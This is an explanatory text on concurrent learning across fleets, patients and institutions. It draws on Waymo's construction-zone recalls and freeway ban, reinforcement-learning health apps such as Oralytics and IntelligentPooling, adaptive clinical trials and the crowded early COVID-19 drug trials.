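Waymo began installing new software on June 16, resumed freeway driving from June 25 and had updated every driverless car by June 29. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed cars that might be in one. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight further incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three on November 9.

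One of these came on November 5, when three taxis entered a construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with workers present. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that its corrections work, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

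On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control. The freeway recall still had no final remedy. The traffic control recall followed a collision that happened after something briefly blocked a car's view of the officer directing it. Waymo had finished updating the fleet for that problem on November 6, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

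The cars entered floodwater and closed lanes because the software rated those actions as best, and nobody chose them in order to learn from them, so none of these failures was exploration. Waymo learned from the results, as a greedy learner does from its mistakes, but it could not control when the failures happened or who was nearby.

Waymo has to show that its cars can handle freeway construction, but the ban prevents them from gathering driverless experience there. SafeOpt has the same problem at the edge of its safe set. Waymo can still use simulation and human supervision. The state's order covers driverless testing, and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. If a specialist brakes before the car reaches the cones, the company can still find out what the software would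 have done, but not how the rest of the encounter would have gone.

### Reconciling the numbers

The recalls have different vehicle counts because each covers a different part of a growing fleet:

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | 5th generation, with software released from August 20 and before November 5, 2025 |
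| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater | 3,791 | 5th and 6th generations |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 5th generation, if able to drive on freeways without a human |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | Closed freeway lanes; manual traffic control | 4,488 each | 5th and 6th generations |

The June figure is higher than the May figure, even though it covers one generation of cars and the May figure covers two. The most likely explanation is that the fleet grew. The May recall counts cars up to April 20 and the June recall counts them up to May 19, so Waymo would have needed to add at least 80 fifth-generation cars, the Jaguars that make up most of its fleet, in a month. Some coverage of the November recalls mistakenly repeated the June figure of 3,871, and The Machine Record notes one such case.

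Most of the same cars appear in every recall, so adding the counts together would count those cars repeatedly. The sum is 19,705, more than four times the number of cars in the fleet. The count of 3,871 is the number of cars running software that could have driven into roadworks, not the number that did. Thirteen recorded events revealed the problem.

### How many miles are enough?

A fleet that drives millions of miles a week gathers evidence far faster than one car could, but evidence about deaths still accumulates slowly because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. For comparison, they used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

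If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−r × m). Suppose the fleet's true rate were as high as the human one. To rule this out with 95 percent confidence, a record without deaths has to be so long that it would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring:

e^(−1.09 × m / 100 million) ≤ 0.05

m ≥ 3.00 × 100 million / 1.09 ≈ 275 million miles

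Each death raises the requirement:

| Deaths observed | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

The test is also easy to fail. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles and have only a 22 percent chance of none. Even a fleet ten times as safe would have about a 25 percent chance of at least one death.

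A fleet's mileage grows in direct proportion to the number of cars, whereas regret per learner improves only with the square root of the number of learners. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour day and night would need more than 12 years to cover 275 million miles. Four thousand cars that each drive 1,000 miles a week would need 69 weeks. Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. If a fleet drove that far without a death, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on its death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, still above the human rate.

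California's 50,000 test miles are useful for finding common faults, but they provide almost no evidence about fatality rates. A company that completed them without a death could rule out only rates more than 5,500 times that of human drivers.

All these calculations assume that the driver stays the same. Waymo's school-bus recall shows what can go wrong when the driver changes. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) states that this behaviour appeared only with that release.

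Every mile before August 20 was therefore evidence about a driver without this fault. The new software was in wide use from mid-September, and Waymo replaced it in stages between November 5 and 17. Even at 4 million miles a week, the fleet would drive only 32 million miles in eight weeks. With no deaths in that distance, the 95 percent upper limit on the death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, nearly nine times the human rate. A fleet that updates its software every couple of months may never drive 275 million miles with any one version.

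Some evidence from before a software update should still count afterwards, because most of the system carries over. But counting all of it assumes that the update made nothing worse, which still has to be established. No formula determines how much weight to give miles driven before the update. It depends on what changed, including any indirect effects. The school-bus fault arose because a change in one part of the software altered the effect of another.

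Companies can assess safety sooner by counting more frequent events. If human drivers do something dangerous once every 100,000 miles, 300,000 miles without it are enough to show a lower rate, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week covers that distance in about half a day. Waymo found the school-bus fault this way. The first known case was on September 22, and in October engineers investigated a rise in how often its cars passed stopped buses. There had been no collisions, so a count of crashes would have missed the fault. California's new rules also require companies to report hard braking during tests, among other warning signs. However, a company has to know what to count, and an update may reduce hard braking while making some rarer danger worse.

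The repair also needed testing. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed to stop cars from passing school buses, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update. The later period was longer and the fleet was larger, so the comparison needs some care. But as with the closed lanes, a fix for the whole fleet did not end the problem.

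Evidence on less extreme outcomes favours Waymo. The company reports less than a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers would have had, although this is an average over many software versions. Fleet growth can hide the improvement. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more on the road, while its crash rate per million miles has been falling, according to Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Total regret and regret per learner can diverge in the same way. The crash rate matters to a passenger choosing a taxi, but the total number of crashes affects whether a city has enough ambulances.

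### When the cars share a road

The model of separate copies works reasonably well for recognising cones or floodwater, because one car's judgement does not change the cones that another car sees. It fails for choosing routes, because each car can slow the others on its road. Suppose 1,000 cars travel between the same two places every morning, each taking either a side road or a main road. The side road always takes 25 minutes. The main road takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 50 cars on it.

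| How the cars divide | Cars on the main road | Time on the main road | Average time for all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take the main road | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| No car can gain by switching | 750 | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Lowest total time | 375 | 17.5 minutes | 22.2 minutes |

A fleet that shares data perfectly and always takes the route that looked best yesterday will keep switching between routes. On the first day, all the cars take the empty main road and need 30 minutes. The side road would have been quicker, so they all take it on the second day. The main road would then have taken only 10 minutes, so they all go back to it on the third. If each car instead chooses at random, with a 37.5 percent chance of taking the main road, the fleet's total travel time is close to the minimum every day. Diversity among learners normally helps because they discover more, but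 here it also spreads the cars across both roads, which would help even if they had nothing left to discover.

A small trial will not reveal the problem. If 370 cars already use the main road and a navigation company sends five more, those five arrive in 17.5 minutes and appear to save 7.5 minutes. If the company then sends all 1,000 cars that way, each loses 5 minutes compared with the side road. The same kind of interference distorts A/B tests of recommendation services, but there it comes from shared training data instead of traffic.

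Theorists study such situations as congestion games, in which how good an option is depends on how many players choose it. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for players who learn the delays only by travelling. The number of trials these methods require grows polynomially with the number of players and streets, and does not depend on the number of routes. This matters because the number of routes grows much faster than the number of streets. The road network in Russo and colleagues' commuting example has 220 streets and 184,756 routes.

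Their players learn to reach an equilibrium, where no car can gain by switching. In the example above, that is the 25-minute outcome. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2009), Roughgarden proved that if delays grow linearly with traffic and every player's average regret vanishes, the average total travel time is at most 2.5 times the lowest possible. In the example, it is only 1.13 times the lowest. Still, each learner can have almost no regret while the group wastes time, which cannot happen when learners work in separate copies.

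A single company could do better by assigning routes, but then 625 passengers would spend 7.5 minutes longer on the road than the other 375. It could rotate the slower route among its customers, as YouTube did with its exploring traffic. A passenger in a hurry might still switch to a competitor that always offers the faster route.

Vehicles can also improve traffic for others. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2025) describes a November 2022 test of 100 cars with specially trained cruise control, each with a human driver, in rush-hour traffic on a freeway near Nashville. The controllers had learned in simulations built from recorded traffic on the same freeway. Each car used only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and it left slightly more room so that waves of braking died out behind it. In simulated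 heavy congestion, fuel use fell by up to 20 percent across all vehicles when fewer than 5 percent of them had the controller. On the road, camera data indicated energy savings of about 15 to 20 percent around the controlled cars.

The road result is less certain than the simulated one because it is a trend in noisy camera data. Still, many vehicles on a real road ran one learned policy to improve traffic as a group. The policy was trained beforehand in simulation, so the vehicles were not learning concurrently on the road either. A reward based only on each car's own fuel use would have missed much of the benefit, because many of the savings went to the drivers behind.

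The December 2025 power cut in San Francisco showed the opposite effect. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* recounts that traffic lights went dark and robotaxis stopped in the road, causing gridlock. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

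A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. The trouble arose because the cars shared the streets and the remote staff. If the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power cut raises the number they receive from 5 a minute to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute. A car that asks for help after half an hour then has 600 requests ahead of it and waits 30 minutes. While it waits, it may block cars that don't need help. Under the new California DMV rules, companies have to answer emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of a closed emergency area within two minutes. Both limits will be hardest to meet when one event affects the whole fleet.

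## How do health programmes learn across patients?

Health programmes have much less data to learn from than Waymo, whose cars drive millions of miles a week. Someone who brushes their teeth twice a day supplies at most two results a day. A traffic cone also looks much the same from every car, whereas a reminder that helps one patient may annoy another. A programme therefore has to decide how much one patient's results should influence the treatment of others.

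### How much to pool

Suppose an app can suggest that people take a short walk. A suggestion adds 4 minutes of walking on average, but the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The same person's results vary more from one occasion to the next, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, because people are sometimes busy, tired or caught in the rain.

If the app keeps a separate model for each person, it learns slowly. After five suggestions to a typical person, there is about a one in three chance that the results average below zero, making a helpful suggestion look harmful. With full pooling, the app fits one model to everybody and soon learns that suggestions help on average. But if the true effects follow a bell curve, about 16 percent of people walk less after a suggestion, and the app will keep sending them suggestions no matter how many more people it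 learns from.

Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It uses a hierarchical model, in which each person's effect is the population average plus a personal deviation. Once the app knows the population average well, its estimate for one person is

estimate = B × the person's own average + (1 − B) × the population average

B = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of results from that person, σ is the standard deviation of single results and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. In this example σ²/τ² is 400/16, or 25. For somebody whose own results average −6 minutes, the three approaches give:

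| Results from this person | Separate model | Full pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −6 | +4 | +2.3 |
| 25 | −6 | +4 | −1.0 |
| 100 | −6 | +4 | −4.0 |

With partial pooling, the estimate falls below zero after 17 results. If the true effects varied by only 2 minutes, it would take 67 results, because an average of −6 would more probably be due to chance. The right amount of pooling therefore depends on how much people differ, which is hard to guess before a programme starts.

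### Estimating how much people differ

*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) combines a hierarchical model with Thompson sampling and estimates the differences between people as it runs. Each person has their own posterior. At regular intervals, the program finds the values of σ and τ that best explain all the data so far and updates everyone's posterior.

They tested it in simulations built from an earlier trial of an activity app, with 32 users who each stayed for ten weeks. In one version, the users belonged to two hidden groups. Members of the first did best with a three-minute activity suggestion in 75 percent of situations, and members of the second in only 25 percent. Otherwise a 30-second suggestion was better. The program had to choose the longer suggestion with a probability between 10 and 80 percent, so even a perfect policy would have sent it 62.5 percent of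 the time to the first group and 27.5 percent to the second. The actual figures were:

| Method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Full pooling | 49% | 46% |
| Separate models | 65% | 49% |
| Gang of Bandits | 57% | 35% |
| IntelligentPooling | 59% | 36% |

Across the simulations, IntelligentPooling had on average 26 percent less regret than the leading existing methods. Gang of Bandits, an older method, did about as well on this measure, but it needs information about which users resemble one another. Full pooling did very well when all the users were alike.

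The evidence for partial pooling comes more from these simulations than from theory. Tomkins and colleagues prove a regret bound of about d × N × √T for N users, d features and T decisions in total. The usual bounds for N separate learners add up to about d × √(N × T), which is smaller, so the theorem doesn't show that pooling helps.

A live trial tested the program with ten people with mildly raised blood pressure who were taking part in a 90-day study of an app called HeartSteps v2. The program also used data from ten people who had joined earlier. It had up to five chances a day to send a walking suggestion, but could use only about 23 percent of them because people were already active, had recently received a message or were out of contact. The ten people received an average of one suggestion every five days, or about 18 each.

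Users typically took about 87 steps in the half hour after a suggestion, compared with about 38 when the app sent nothing. That gap does not measure the effect of the suggestions, because the program was more likely to send them when it predicted they would work.

To compare the ways of pooling, Tomkins and colleagues fitted all three models to the trial's data. The separate models barely changed from their starting values, while the other two learned faster. In one context, suggestions seemed to help one participant but not another, and full pooling might have sent the second person too many. An earlier draft, *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020), reports that the program's decisions differed more from those of full pooling for people who had supplied more data. The correlation was 0.56, which is weak evidence with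 ten people. The trial showed that the method can run in real time, but it was too small to show whether people became more active.

### A toothbrushing coach

A larger trial used full pooling. It tested Oralytics, an app that works with an electric toothbrush and sends prompts to encourage better brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which enrolled 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles between September 2023 and July 2024. About five people joined every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days. The program decided whether to send a prompt twice a day, or 140 times per person. An engineering fault spoiled the data of seven people, so the analysis covers 72.

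The program's inputs were the time of day, how well the person had brushed over the past week, how many prompts they had recently received and whether they had opened the app the day before. The reward was the quality of brushing, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for prompts likely to make later ones less effective. This penalty lets a bandit algorithm partly account for after-effects without a full MDP. Every Sunday morning, the program updated one shared model with all participants' data, so people who joined late started with a model already trained on earlier participants' data.

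Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with a probability equal to the chance, given the data, that prompts help. The problem is that, if prompts make no difference, identical trials can send them at very different rates. Suppose one trial estimates their effect at +0.1 seconds and another at −0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The first would send prompts 84 percent of the time and the second 16 percent. Even with far more data, two such trials could still disagree this much, because the estimates and their standard deviations would shrink together.

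Oralytics instead used a smooth curve that turns the estimated effect into a probability. Effects of +0.1 and −0.1 seconds then give almost the same probability, so a repeat of the trial should produce a similar policy. This mattered because the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the trial, require researchers to register their methods in advance. The team therefore had to fix the learning algorithm before the trial and could not adjust it by hand while it ran.

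### Did the algorithm learn anything?

During the trial, the estimated benefit of a prompt rose steadily in some situations. That alone doesn't prove that the algorithm learned something true, because random choices and noisy results can produce a similar trend. Trella and colleagues therefore built a simulation of each participant from the trial's data. For each of 16 situations, they changed the simulation so that prompts had no benefit there, ran the trial again 500 times and compared the results with the real one. Three of the situations show the range of outcomes:

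| Situation | Estimate in the real trial | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, poor brushing, few recent prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Probably not |
| Morning, nearly ideal brushing, more prompts, app opened | Prompts don't help | Probably not |
| Morning, poor brushing, more prompts, app not opened | Prompts help | Yes |

The first two results are plausible, since people who already brush well have little to gain from a prompt. These results are decent evidence that the algorithm learned something from a few dozen people. But the simulations rely on models fitted to the same trial, and with 16 situations, one is more likely to stand out by luck.

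Trella and colleagues also used the simulation to check the decision to pool. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with full pooling and 69.4 with separate models. The difference is too large to be simulation noise, but a third of a second hardly matters when dentists recommend two minutes. The quarter of participants who brushed worst showed no clear difference. Full pooling therefore did no harm on these measures, but the team did not test partial pooling, which might have done better.

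None of this shows how much the prompts improved brushing. The trial's planned main analysis compares brushing after a prompt with brushing when the program sent none, but the team does not appear to have published it yet.

### When the software fails

A shared program can fail for all its patients at once, as it can for a fleet of cars. The Oralytics team prepared for this by sending each phone a fresh schedule every morning, covering the rest of the person's time in the trial. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, explain that the first day of the schedule used the latest data and the following two weeks used a simplified version. After that, each decision was a coin toss. The team needed all three of its fallbacks:

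| Failure | People affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| The learning program went down twice, for two days each time | 23 and 24 | Phones followed the last schedule they had received |
| The program could not read its database on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | A coin toss decided each prompt |
| App data were missing on eight days | 1 each day | The program stored the results but did not learn from them |

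The two long failures probably affected nearly everyone enrolled at the time. Deciding by coin toss is a reasonable fallback for toothbrushing prompts, because neither sending nor withholding a prompt is dangerous, and the data remain useful for analysis. With drugs, the fallback would have to be the standard treatment.

Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions*, turn this experience into guidelines. They sort problems into three levels:

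- Red problems harm participants' experience or make the data useless, for example if somebody gets far too many prompts. Staff should fix them immediately.
- Yellow problems stop the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, although a fallback can take over.
- Green problems are gaps in the records that could mislead later analysis.

Staff in the Oralytics trial checked the number of prompts every day. Early on, they noticed that very few participants had any scheduled. The algorithm was working, but another program had sent blank schedules to some phones before the algorithm finished. Engineers fixed this by the next business day.

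The second case in the guidelines is MiWaves, an app with 122 participants that was designed to help young adults use less cannabis. On the first day, staff removed several people who had signed up fraudulently, but the learning program still counted them as active, so one participant received the message meant for another. The engineers corrected the fault within a day.

The algorithm did not send an unreasonable number of prompts in either trial, but these checks mainly detect technical failures. The guidelines' definition of a learning failure explicitly excludes poor starting assumptions and changes in the population, so a programme could pass every check while learning the wrong thing.

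### Prompts that arrived too late

One weakness of the Oralytics trial, unrelated to pooling, was that the program chose whether to send a prompt but left each person's prompt times as they had set them at the start. Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors*, looked at 1,808 mornings and evenings in which a participant both received a prompt and brushed. In 47.6 percent of them, the person had already brushed when the prompt arrived.

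Late prompts also slow learning. If half of all prompts arrive too late to work, the average effect is half as large, and detecting it takes about four times as much data. More participants could have helped measure this weaker effect, but the algorithm could not have found a better time to send prompts because it had no option to change the time.

A second trial, originally planned for spring 2025, is now under way. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Personalized Digital Coaching for Oral Hygiene Adherence*, it compares digital coaching with ordinary instruction in 230 adults over 19 weeks, and reinforcement learning adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the coaching prompts. But Gullapalli and colleagues report that the program sends each prompt with a fixed probability of 50 percent and learns only the timing.

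The program predicts when each person will next brush and schedules the prompt before then, leaving a larger margin if the prediction is less certain. Each person in the new trial has a separate model, which uses data from the first trial's participants only to set its starting values.

Among the first 20 people to finish, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with the 48.8 percent that their own chosen times would have achieved. There was no significant gain with a window of one or two hours. In tests on data from the first trial, a simple linear model predicted brushing times better than a neural network, probably because there was little data per person. Learned times could be worse than fixed ones for someone with a very irregular routine.

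These early results cover timing only, not whether people brushed better. The trial is due to end in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

### Advice for doctors

Clinical decision support is software that advises doctors and nurses, for example with an alert about a dangerous drug combination. Most of it uses fixed rules or a fixed model, so a hospital can test it once and know what it will do next month. A tool that keeps learning may need new checks after every update.

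Learning from the results is also difficult because a tool's advice changes them. Suppose a tool warns of a severe infection, the doctor treats the patient early, and the patient recovers. If the tool then trains on that record without accounting for the treatment, it may learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

Hospitals can still improve fixed tools by comparing versions in randomized tests. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, had good reason to try this because in one year it showed its doctors millions of alerts and made about 19,000 calls to recently discharged patients (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019, *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*). In one of its first experiments, new telephone scripts shortened the calls and led more people to book an annual check-up, according to Fierce Healthcare's *NYU Langone took a page from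 other industries' playbooks to improve care*.

*Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to alerts about flu and tobacco, and concluded that hospitals could use it to develop and evaluate alerts quickly. Hospitals that use it learn in large batches, and people decide what to change after each test.

An alert can do well in such a test and still make the whole system worse. Horwitz (2024), in *Optimizing Provider Decision-Making with Clinical Decision Support Tools and Behavioral Nudges*, warns that alerts can annoy doctors, tire them out or go unread. Suppose a doctor reads 20 alerts per shift, and ten tools each send two. If one tool starts sending four, the doctor receives 22 and reads 20 of them at random. The doctor now reads an average of 3.6 alerts from that tool instead of 2, so its test looks like a success,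 but reads 1.6 fewer from the other nine combined. If all ten tools double their alerts, the doctor receives 40 and still reads an average of two from each.

The tools share the doctor's attention as cars share a road, so a hospital needs to measure the effect on all alerts together. It should also assign versions by doctor or ward instead of by patient. Otherwise the same doctor sees both versions, and fatigue from one affects how they respond to the other.

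Regulation is another reason to keep a model fixed. In the United States, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to medical device software generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although some software that only advises doctors falls outside the device rules. A 2022 change in the law allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to list the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess the risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

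The plan sets out in advance how the software may change, as the Oralytics team did by registering its algorithm before the trial. Such a plan is easier to write for occasional, tested updates than for a program that learns from every patient.

### Today's patients and later ones

Assigning treatments partly for the benefit of later patients is much more contentious than risking a badly timed toothbrushing prompt, which does little harm. A conventional trial gives each treatment to an equal share of patients until the end. Adaptive allocation gives more of the new patients whichever treatment has done better so far. Dose-finding trials can add safety limits like those in SafeOpt.

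A school eye-care programme in Botswana planned to use Thompson sampling to choose between reminder messages, according to *Protocol for an automated, pragmatic, embedded, adaptive randomised controlled trial*. About 1,000 children would join each day, and every 24 hours the algorithm would set the share of children assigned to each message to the probability that the message was the best. The starting assumptions carried about as much weight as 200 results, so that chance results in the first few hours would not determine which message most children received.

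Supporters argue that adaptive allocation exposes fewer people to inferior treatments. Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials*, note that earlier research found ethical and statistical benefits, especially in trials with many treatments. They extend the approach to trials that assign patients to treatments more than once, for instance if the first treatment does not work.

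With two treatments, however, unequal groups make the comparison less precise. Suppose 60 percent of patients recover with treatment A and 50 percent with treatment B. A trial that splits 400 patients equally gives B to 200 of them. If 80 percent of patients get A instead, the trial needs about 625 patients for the same precision, but only 125 of them get B.

If the equal trial correctly picks A and the next 225 patients all receive it, about 355 of the first 625 patients would recover, compared with 362 or 363 in the unequal trial. The unequal split helps seven or eight more people recover, but it needs 225 more patients to give an answer. If more than 75 people outside the trial get B in the meantime because doctors don't yet know that A is better, the delay outweighs the gain. Adaptive allocation therefore makes more sense for a rare disease, where most patients may be in the trial, than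 in an epidemic such as COVID-19, where many thousands of people outside the trial may be waiting for the answer.

Adaptive allocation can also bias the results. If a treatment does badly at first through bad luck, fewer patients get it, so its average has less chance to recover. In *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026) simulated two identical options and applied a standard test that should wrongly find a difference 5 percent of the time. In one case it did so 10.8 percent of the time.

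Their remedy resembles the check on Oralytics. They simulate the same algorithm many times with identical options, measure how large a difference arises by chance, and require the real difference to be larger. This lowered the error rate in that case to 4.9 percent. The remedy does not restore the precision lost through unequal groups, so they also let researchers specify how undesirable a longer trial would be and choose an algorithm accordingly.

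Changes over time are a separate source of bias. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good, but 40 percent of the first 200 patients recover and 60 percent of the next 200, because hospital care has improved. If the program splits the first 200 equally and then gives A to 80 percent of the rest, A's overall recovery rate will be 52 percent and B's 46 percent. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing patients only with others who joined in the same period.

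The problem of consent is harder to solve with statistics. Doctors usually justify assigning treatments at random by saying that experts do not know which is better. Thompson sampling gives treatment A to 80 percent of patients only when A has an 80 percent chance of being better. Most patients who knew this would ask for A, and the trial would then stop producing evidence about treatment B. Supporters can reply that an 80 percent chance is far from proof and that an equal split would give B to even more people. But a trial with an equal split can keep its early results confidential, whereas the shares in an adaptive trial may reveal them.

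When a patient joins also matters more in an adaptive programme. Tomkins and colleagues simulated users for whom activity suggestions eventually became counterproductive. In their tenth week, the first group to join still received suggestions 30 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for the last group. They suggest that other models might treat the groups more equally. Until such models are in use, people who can wait have a reason to join late, and those who need treatment immediately are more likely to be among the first patients, from whom the programme learns.

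## What happens when nobody coordinates the exploration?

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, doctors had no proven drug against it, and hospitals around the world began testing candidates at the same time. Nobody decided which hospital should test what, so the early trials are a rare large-scale record of uncoordinated exploration.

People, not learning algorithms, designed and ran these trials, so they are only partly comparable to concurrent learning. Like concurrent learners, the investigators faced the same unknown facts and had to act before they saw one another's results. But they shared results slowly or not at all, and they competed for patients, funding and publications. The trials show how separate institutions can duplicate work, but they are not evidence about which algorithm would do better.

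### A hundred trials of one drug

Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues (2020), in *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*, searched registries, preprint servers and literature databases for trials from the pandemic's first 100 days. Their corrected count was 683 trials, with a median target of 118 participants. Hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, featured in 110 of them. By July 6, 2020, only 35 trials had finished, and 19 of those had published results. Among 112 other trials whose investigators supplied recruitment figures, the median trial had reached 15 percent of its target.

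A trial with 118 patients can reliably detect only a very large effect on deaths. Suppose a quarter of hospital patients die with usual care and a drug reduces this to a fifth, which would be an important success. If half of the 118 get the drug, a standard test has about a 10 percent chance of detecting the benefit. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require about 2,200 patients.

Running many small trials also produces false successes. If a drug does nothing and 110 trials test it, about three of them will show a statistically significant benefit by chance.

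Of the 104 hydroxychloroquine trials with fewer than 5,000 participants, 86 appeared in the registries after the first large one, so their investigators could have known it was coming. Investigators planned to recruit 75,217 people across the 104 trials, almost as many as in the four largest hydroxychloroquine trials (77,000). Meanwhile, none of the 683 trials tested social distancing or lockdowns, which were affecting billions of people.

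This resembles the crowding of UCB learners on the parallel chains. Like those learners, the investigators had seen much the same evidence. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* attributes the drug's popularity mainly to laboratory results, its effects on the immune system, its known safety record and its oral form. Janiaud and colleagues suspect that attention from politicians and the media also contributed.

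Institutions started plenty of trials despite the temptation to free-ride, but many patients took unproven drugs outside them. In one group of 1,376 New York inpatients in March and April 2020, 59 percent received hydroxychloroquine. Patients who took it outside a trial accepted the risk of an uncertain treatment, but doctors could learn little from them without a randomised comparison group.

### How many of the trials were useful?

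Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, examined 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020. They called a trial informative if it met three conditions:

- No earlier trial had the same phase, purpose, type of patient, treatment, comparison group and main outcome.
- It was randomised and double-blind, with a suitable comparison group and outcome, and it included people aged 60 or over.
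- It recruited enough patients in reasonable time.

They could assess all three for 194 trials, and 29.9 percent passed.

Only 4.1 percent of trials were redundant by the strict definition. That definition could exclude a trial just because it measured the death rate where an earlier one had measured the time to death. When Hutchinson and colleagues ignored differences in outcome and comparison group, 81.9 percent of trials resembled an earlier one. The true amount of wasteful duplication probably lies between these figures, because some similar trials are useful for checking each other's results.

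The overall pass rate may understate the trials' quality. Most trials that failed on design did so because they were not double-blind, and RECOVERY, the most successful of the large trials, was not blinded either. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, because recording a death leaves little room for judgement.

*The scientific chaos phase of the great pandemic* (Adami and Ries, 2023) followed 593 of the earliest registered COVID-19 trials for more than two years. Investigators had abandoned 103 of them, most often because they could not find enough patients, though many gave no reason. The 261 trials of conventional drugs covered 94 drugs, but 83 of these trials tested hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine, and investigators abandoned 32 of those. By late 2022, only 139 of the 490 trials still listed as active or completed had published results.

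Abandoned trials exposed patients to uncertain treatments and often gave no usable answer. In the language of concurrent learning, the investigators' choices of what to test lacked diversity, and many investigators could not keep their commitment to finish.

### One trial for many treatments

A platform trial tests several treatments for one disease under a single protocol. Investigators can drop a treatment once its effect is clear and add another without setting up a new trial. All the treatments share a comparison group that gets usual care.

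Drug trials need fewer patients when they share a comparison group. Testing four drugs in separate trials, each with 1,000 treated patients and 1,000 on usual care, would take 8,000 patients. A platform trial could get the same precision with 4,500, by giving each drug to 750 patients and comparing them all with one group of 1,500 on usual care. Two-thirds of its patients would get one of the drugs, compared with half in the separate trials.

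RECOVERY, which began in British hospitals, enrolled more than 12,000 patients in just over four months. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the literature, reports that 421 of the trial's 1,561 patients on hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days (27.0 percent), compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0 percent). Allowing for chance, the result was compatible with anything from 3 percent fewer deaths to 23 percent more, so it ruled out a large benefit. RECOVERY also tested a combination of two antiviral drugs, lopinavir and ritonavir. According to *Efficacy of antiviral therapies for COVID-19*, 23 percent of patients on the combination died, compared with 22 percent on usual care.

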